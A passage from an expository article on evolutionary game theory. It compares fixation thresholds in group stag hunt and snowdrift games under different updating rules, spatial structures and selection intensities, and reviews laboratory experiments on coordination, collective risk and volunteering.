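For the snowdrift game, the same comparison is b − c/d > cH_(d−1), or b/c > H_d. Both games' thresholds equal those of a large mixed population. With a finite number m of communities, the losses within communities are multiplied by m/(m − 1), and the thresholds exactly match those of a mixed population of md individuals. For two communities of five, b/c must exceed 9 in the stag hunt and 4.37 in the snowdrift game.

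Dividing the population nevertheless changes how often takeovers happen. With many communities, a lone cooperator is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over exactly when a lone defector is less likely than a neutral mutant to do so. In groups of five, the division therefore lowers the b/e that a lone hunter needs from 15 to 5, but raises the b/e that hunters need to resist a lone defector from 3 to 5. In the snowdrift game, it raises the b/c that a lone shoveller needs from 1.74 to 2.28, but lowers the b/c needed to resist a lone defector from 5 to 2.28.

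These results hold for four of the six updating rules that Pires and Broom consider. In the other two, which include death–birth updating, the first of the two individuals in each replacement is chosen at random, and payoffs affect only the choice of the second.

| Where payoffs enter | Stag hunt: b/e above | Groups of five | Snowdrift game: b/c above | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, or choice of the pair | d | 5 | H_d | 2.28 |
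| Second choice only | d/2 | 2.5 | H_d − dH_(d−1)/[2(d − 1)] | 0.98 |

These two rules double the effect of competition between communities. Under death–birth updating, for example, an outsider competes with a community's residents for a vacant place. Cooperators from a rich community easily win places among poor defectors, and defectors seldom win places among rich cooperators, so the difference in payoffs helps cooperators in both cases. Payoffs also matter less inside a community. If a community of two has one cooperator and one defector and one of them dies, the other almost always replaces it, regardless of their payoffs.

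At b/c = 3, selection favours shovelling in communities of up to 231 members under these two rules, compared with ten under the other four. How the communities are connected does not affect any of these results if movement between them is rare enough.

### Why lattices often reduce shovelling

Simulations had earlier suggested that local interaction harms cooperation in the snowdrift game. The best-known ones appeared in *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game*, which Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli published in *Nature* in 2004. Individuals on a lattice played two-player games with their neighbours and imitated neighbours who earned more. Over much of the range of costs, the share of cooperators was lower than the 1 − c/(2b − c) found in a mixed population, and if the cost was high enough, cooperators died out.

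*Evolutionary game theory* (2009) explains that the result surprised researchers because lattices were known to help cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and the snowdrift game favours cooperation more than the prisoner's dilemma does. An earlier paper by Timothy Killingback and Doebeli had also found that spatial structure promoted cooperation in the equivalent hawk–dove game.

Part of the explanation is the shape of the clusters that cooperators form. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survive in large, compact clusters. In the snowdrift game, according to *Coveting thy neighbors fitness as a means to resolve social dilemmas* (2011), they form only small, thread-like ones, because players do better by doing the opposite of their neighbours. Having four neighbours each is best for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and worst for it in the snowdrift game.

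The updating rule also matters, even under weak selection. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) shows that in this limit a random network in which everyone has the same number of neighbours acts like a mixed population with modified payoffs, and that the modification depends on the rule. In the two-player snowdrift game with b = 4 and c = 3, 40 per cent cooperate in a mixed population. When each player has four neighbours, death–birth updating raises the share to 78 per cent and pairwise comparison lowers it to 30 per cent.

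Pairwise comparison multiplies the distance of the stable share of cooperators from one half by k/(k − 2), so a minority of cooperators becomes smaller and a majority larger. With four neighbours the factor is 2, so cooperators die out on the network if their stable share in a mixed population is below 25 per cent, and take over if it is above 75 per cent. This agrees with the finding in *Evolutionary game theory* that spatial structure helps cooperation when the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is low and harms it when that payoff is high. The comparison of ρC with ρD does not change, because the stable share is one half at b/c = 1.5 in both kinds of population. Hauert and Doebeli measured the share of cooperators, so their result does not contradict a weak-selection rule about fixation.

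They also used strong selection. Under weak selection, clusters form almost independently of the game because neighbours copy one another, and the game then slightly favours one side or the other at the boundaries. Under strong selection, the game itself shapes the clusters. The snowdrift game breaks up large clusters of cooperators because a defector at the edge can exploit several cooperators at once, which removes much of the clustering that the weak-selection formulas rely on.

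Simulations of larger groups gave similar results. In *Threshold games and cooperation on multiplayer graphs* (Mikkelsen and Bach, 2016), 300 individuals played games with a threshold and a fixed cost. Each adjusted its probability of cooperating according to the average payoffs of the cooperators and defectors it had met. Most networks reduced cooperation compared with full mixing. The more local the links, the lower the cost had to be for cooperation to survive. Individuals behaved as if they belonged to a much smaller mixed population, where spite matters more.

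### Games that change with the players' behaviour

On a network, the benefit may also depend on how two neighbours behaved earlier. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, study two-player games in which mutual cooperation leads to a game with a higher benefit b₁, and any other outcome to one with a lower benefit b₂. This helps cooperation in the donation game, but in the snowdrift game it raises the ratio b₁/c above which a lone cooperator is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over.

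In a large population where everyone is connected, this threshold rises from 1.25 to 1.25 + (b₁ − b₂)/(2c). A lone shoveller produces only b₂, so cooperators lose some of the advantage they have while rare. On a network where one central individual is linked to many pairs of neighbours, the threshold rises from 1.13 to 1.52 when b₁ − b₂ = c. Zhang and colleagues also found that the threshold rises in networks of grooming macaques, beetles, dolphins and the members of a karate club.

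The change has no effect on the comparison of ρC with ρD under death–birth updating, when everyone has the same number of neighbours. With the two benefits, the σ condition becomes

σ(b₁ − c/2) + (b₂ − c) > b₂.

Since b₂ appears on both sides, b₁/c must still exceed 1/σ + 1/2. In a two-player stag hunt, the same arrangement would change neither comparison, because a hunter whose partner defects gets no benefit that b₂ could reduce.

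## Stronger selection and experiments with human groups

Under the most widely used imitation rule, stronger selection does not change either threshold for ρC > ρD. It does change how often takeovers succeed and how long they take. In the snowdrift game, they can take so long that comparing ρC with ρD no longer predicts what a population does.

### Why the ranking holds at any intensity

The imitation rule of Pacheco and colleagues uses a switching probability that physicists call the Fermi function. If cooperators earn Δ(j) more than defectors when there are j of them, a defector who compares itself with a cooperator is exp(wΔ(j)) times as likely to switch as a cooperator who compares itself with a defector, where w is the intensity of selection. Multiplying these ratios over all mixed populations, as for the Moran process, gives

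ρC/ρD = exp(w[Δ(1) + Δ(2) + ... + Δ(N−1)]).

*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* gives this formula for pairs. In groups of d, the sum in brackets is

(N/d)(g_0 + ... + g_(d−1)) − (payoff when the whole group cooperates − payoff when the whole group defects).

The intensity w multiplies the sum without changing its sign, so a strategy that is ahead at w = 0.0001 is also ahead at w = 100. The table shows this for groups of five in a population of 1,000, with b = 6 and e = 1 in the stag hunt and b = 3 and c = 1 in the snowdrift game. The time spent cooperating is calculated assuming that every takeover finishes before the next mutation.

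| w | Stag hunt: ρC | Stag hunt: ρD | Time cooperating | Snowdrift: ρC | Snowdrift: ρD | Time cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00097 | 0.00095 | 50.5% | 0.00102 | 0.00101 | 50.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.00073 | 0.00060 | 55% | 0.0012 | 0.0011 | 54% |
| 0.01 | 0.000018 | 0.0000026 | 88% | 0.0065 | 0.0016 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 6 × 10⁻²⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³³ | Almost 100% | 0.18 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | Almost 100% |

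As selection strengthens, a slight preference for cooperation becomes overwhelming in both games. But in the stag hunt, takeovers almost never happen. At w = 0.1, if a lone hunter appeared every second, the first successful takeover would take far longer than the age of the universe. The population stays at whichever extreme it reached first, as it does in the replicator dynamics. In the snowdrift game, a lone shoveller's chance of taking over keeps rising, while a lone defector's first rises above the neutral value of 0.001 and then falls far below it.

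### The comparison with a neutral mutant

The last column for ρD shows that whether it exceeds 1/N can change with the intensity of selection, even when the ranking of ρC and ρD does not. The relevant quantity is the product wN. The one-third law applies when wN is much smaller than 1. When wN is much larger than 1, a strategy that does badly while rare has almost no chance of taking over.

Mathematicians express this as a question about the order of two limits. One can let selection become weak and then let the population grow, or let the population grow first. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, worked out both orders for two-player games. The condition for ρC > ρD is the same in both, but the condition for ρC > 1/N is not. If the population grows first, a rare cooperator must earn more than the defectors around it, and the unweighted sum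 of the gains from switching to cooperation must be at least zero. In pairs, a lone shoveller then needs b/c of at least 1.5 instead of more than 1.25. A lone stag hunter needs b/e above 3 if selection becomes weak first, but if the population grows first, it is never more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, however large the benefit.

The same reasoning applies to groups. When wN is large, a mutant lineage is effectively blocked if its cumulative payoff advantage, summed from its first appearance, is negative at any stage. A hunter's total is negative from the start. A shoveller's total rises until the population reaches the stable mixture and then falls to N(b − cH_d)/d at full cooperation, so it stays positive throughout only if b/c exceeds H_d. The table gives the smallest b/e or b/c for groups of five.

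| Condition | Stag hunt, weak selection first | Stag hunt, large population first | Snowdrift, weak selection first | Snowdrift, large population first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρC > 1/N | 15 | Never | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| ρC > ρD | 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| ρD < 1/N | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2.28 |

The three thresholds merge into one in the snowdrift game but move further apart in the stag hunt, because there each strategy can resist invasion by a lone mutant of the other whenever b exceeds e.

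### Other ways of imitating

The ranking of ρC and ρD stays the same under stronger selection because, with the Fermi function, the ratio of the two switching probabilities is exactly exponential in the payoff difference. In *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, Wu, García and colleagues (2013) replaced the Fermi function with a curve of almost the same shape, based on the error function from statistics. In a three-player game, the ranking under weak selection then reversed as selection became stronger.

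The ranking holds in two-player games for any imitation rule in which a larger payoff difference makes switching more likely. The payoff difference Δ(j) changes in equal steps as cooperators spread in these games, so each loss cancels an equal gain, and the remainder has the same sign under every rule. In larger groups Δ(j) follows a curve, and a small disadvantage over many mixtures can offset a large advantage over a few. Which effect is larger depends on how much weight the rule gives to large payoff differences.

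For large payoff differences, the logarithm of the error-function ratio grows with the square of the difference, whereas under the Fermi rule it grows in proportion to the difference. Under strong selection, ρC > ρD therefore requires the squared advantages of cooperators to outweigh their squared disadvantages. In groups of five, this lowers the threshold from 5 to about 3.7 in the stag hunt and from 2.28 to about 1.8 in the snowdrift game. Squaring helps cooperation in both games because the largest payoff difference favours cooperators. A hunter gains b − e when everyone else hunts, and a shoveller gains b − c when nobody else shovels. In the snowdrift game with b/c = 2, weak selection favours defection and strong selection favours cooperation.

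How payoff affects reproduction matters in a similar way. Linear and exponential fitness agree under weak selection, but *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* notes that such choices are not equivalent under stronger selection. On networks, *Evolutionary game theory* reports that strong selection often has opposite effects in two-player stag hunts and snowdrift games. As selection weakens, the effect of the network shrinks and becomes more similar in the two games.

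### More than two strategies

With a third strategy, the ranking can change with selection intensity even under the Fermi rule. Wu, García and colleagues show this in a public goods game with cooperators, defectors, and punishers, who contribute and also pay to fine defectors. Punishers are the most common type under weak selection, but defectors overtake them at moderate intensities.

The long-run shares of two strategies depend on a single ratio, ρC/ρD, but those of three depend on six fixation probabilities, one for each strategy invading each of the others, which change at different rates as w rises. In about a quarter of two-player games with three strategies and randomly drawn payoffs, the ranking of the strategies changed at least once, and this proportion rose quickly with the number of strategies. Wu, García and colleagues proved that two strategies can swap places at an intermediate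 intensity even if weak and strong selection lead to the same result, so checking only the two extremes is not enough.

The thresholds b/e > d and b/c > H_d have limited relevance to real groups, because their members can usually also punish, leave, or cooperate only if others did so last time.

### Stuck at the mixture

The snowdrift game is more fragile than the stag hunt in another way. Selection favours cooperation in groups of five with b/c = 3, but the stable mixture has only about 36 per cent cooperators. An observer would see mostly cooperation only if the population left that mixture.

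Selection pulls the population back whenever chance moves it away. According to *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, the average time before one strategy takes over therefore grows exponentially with both N and w. Individual times vary widely around that average. For the example with N = 1,000 and w = 0.1, this average is tens of millions of generations of N updates each. When one strategy does take over, it is almost always cooperation, because the running total of payoff differences that the population must overcome is about half as large in that direction.

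Full cooperation then does not last long. A lone defector has almost no chance of taking over, but it has about one chance in fifty of spreading far enough to return the population to 36 per cent cooperators, so this happens after roughly fifty mutations. The population is fully cooperative most of the time only if fewer than about one update in a billion produces a mutation. At higher mutation rates, defectors are in the majority most of the time, although ρC is about a million times larger than ρD.

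Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, proved a theorem about this problem for two-player games. They measured how far the true long-run distribution of a population differs from the one that fixation probabilities predict. For games with a stable mixture and a fixed intensity of selection, the prediction is accurate only if the mutation rate is below order exp(−N)/√N. For all other games, including the stag hunt, a rate below order 1/(N ln N) is enough. In a population of 100, the first threshold is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which is too small for any biological or cultural process to meet, and the second is about 0.002.

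If selection weakens as the population grows, so that wN stays near 1, the difference between the games disappears and the bound is of order 1/(N ln N) for all of them. In the snowdrift game, the comparison of ρC with ρD is therefore mainly a result about weak selection, even though the formula for their ratio is exact at any selection intensity.

Hauert and McAvoy show the pattern in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*. They calculated how long populations playing in groups of eight spend in uniform and mixed states, at selection intensities of 0.01, 1 and 100 and mutation rates of 1/N, 1/N² and 1/N³. At the lowest intensity, the mutation rate mostly determined the result: the population was nearly always mixed at 1/N and nearly always uniform at the lower rates. At the highest intensity, games with diminishing returns strong enough to support a stable mixture stayed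 mixed even when mutations were very rare. In games with strong economies of scale, nearly every invasion failed. This caused a numerical problem in which the calculated long-run result depended on the starting point, although it should not. The behaviour of a real population would also depend on its starting point for any practical length of time.

### How strongly people respond to payoffs

Whether weak selection describes people depends on how closely they follow payoffs when they imitate one another. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) measured this in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*. They placed participants on a virtual lattice, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and could see how the neighbours had done. Local situations varied widely across the lattice, so the researchers could estimate how the probability of switching strategy depends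 on payoffs. They also found that people changed strategy spontaneously, without a better-paid neighbour to copy, more often than many models assume.

Theorists have drawn different lessons from such experiments. Du and colleagues wrote that people may adjust their strategies with low intensity, which supports the use of weak selection. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* sets the intensity to 1 to match human experiments. At that value, a player has a 73 per cent chance of copying a neighbour who earned 1 more and a 52.5 per cent chance of copying one who earned 0.1 more.

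A selection intensity of 1 can look weak in a single decision but be strong for a population. At this intensity, in a population of 100 with the payoffs from the earlier table, ρC/ρD is about 3 million in the stag hunt and about 100,000 in the snowdrift game. The intensity is also meaningless without a unit of payoff, because measuring earnings in cents instead of dollars divides it by a hundred.

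Frequent spontaneous changes of strategy are a larger problem for the theory than the intensity of selection, because the theory assumes that mutation is rare. With very frequent mutation, the thresholds in groups of five rise to 16 in the stag hunt and 6.2 in the snowdrift game.

### Coordination that needs everyone

Laboratory experiments cannot directly test the comparison of ρC with ρD under weak selection. If a population of 1,000 cooperates 50.4 per cent of the time, distinguishing this share from 50 per cent would require observing tens of thousands of takeovers. Experiments with groups can instead test whether a dividing line exists, how it moves with group size, and how people behave near a predicted mixture. Most public goods experiments are of little use for this because their returns are linear, so the gain from switching does not depend on what the others do.

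The experiment closest to a strict stag hunt is in Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). In groups of 14 to 16, each person chose a number from 1 to 7 in each of ten rounds. A person's earnings for a round were 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the group's lowest number, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A person who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. After each round, the players learned the lowest number.

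If we consider only choices 1 and 7, the cost of cooperating is 60 cents and the benefit is $1.20, so b/e = 2. In a group of 15, the dividing line x* is then about 95 per cent. About a third of the players chose 7 in the first round. The lowest number soon fell to 1 in every group, and by the last round most players chose 1, as expected when the initial share of cooperators is below x*.

Van Huyck and colleagues also had people play in pairs, where the same payoffs put the dividing line at 50 per cent. Most pairs who stayed together for the whole session reached 7. Besides the smaller group size, having a fixed partner may also have helped, because a player can choose 7 for a few rounds at a small loss to encourage the other to follow. In a group of 15, one such player cannot raise the minimum.

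The experiment cannot show whether b/e must exceed d. Each group was its own population, so imitating the best-paid members could never favour cooperation, whatever the benefit. Players also could not see what others earned, so they probably acted on what they expected the minimum to be instead of copying successful players.

### A threshold and a risk of loss

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested a threshold game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Students played in groups of six, and each student received €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise they lost that money too with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the treatment.

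Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one of ten when it was 50 per cent, and none when it was 10 per cent.

The payoffs explain much of this. A student who contributes a fair share of €20 to a successful group keeps €20. In a group where nobody contributes, a student expects to keep €4 at 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Success is clearly better than giving up only at the highest risk, so only that treatment is a stag hunt. Identical groups in that treatment ended at opposite outcomes, as they should in a game with two stable states. But the students could also see each other's contributions and respond over the ten rounds, which the one-shot models leave out, so the result cannot locate a dividing line between the two states.

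### Volunteers in larger groups

In the volunteer's dilemma, one cooperator is enough, and every volunteer pays the full cost e. In theory, each player volunteers less often as the group grows, and the chance that nobody volunteers rises. At equilibrium this chance is (e/b)^(d/(d−1)), which for b/e = 4 is 6 per cent in pairs and 22 per cent in groups of twelve. The same pattern holds when volunteers share the cost.

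In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested the prediction with groups of two to twelve people. As predicted, people volunteered less often in larger groups. But groups with no volunteer became rarer as group size increased, whereas the equilibrium predicts that they become more common.

The researchers attribute the reversal to noise. They assume that people usually choose the better option but err more often when the options are nearly equal in value. At the mixed equilibrium, volunteering and waiting are worth the same, so small errors have a large effect. Noise pulls the volunteering rate towards one half, and in a large group even a moderate rate almost guarantees a volunteer. If everyone tossed a coin, nobody would volunteer in 25 per cent of pairs but in only 0.02 per cent of groups of twelve.

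This matters for the snowdrift game, whose stable mixture comes from the same kind of balance. The finding supports the theory's prediction about individual shares but counts against its prediction about whether the job gets done. It also fits models in which people respond weakly to payoffs or often change strategy at random, such as aspiration dynamics. The experiment does not show whether cooperation would be the more common strategy in the long run, because the groups did not play long enough for volunteering to take over or die out.

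### Pairs in a snowdrift game

In *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007) had pairs of people play either the snowdrift game or the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. People cooperated consistently more in the snowdrift game, as the theory predicts.

Repetition makes the size of the effect hard to interpret. Two strategies that do well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma also succeeded in the repeated snowdrift game: generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection, and a rule of repeating a choice after a good payoff and changing it after a poor one. A model with only unconditional cooperators and defectors does not include these conditional strategies. The two-player experiment also cannot test whether the requirement grows as slowly as H_d.
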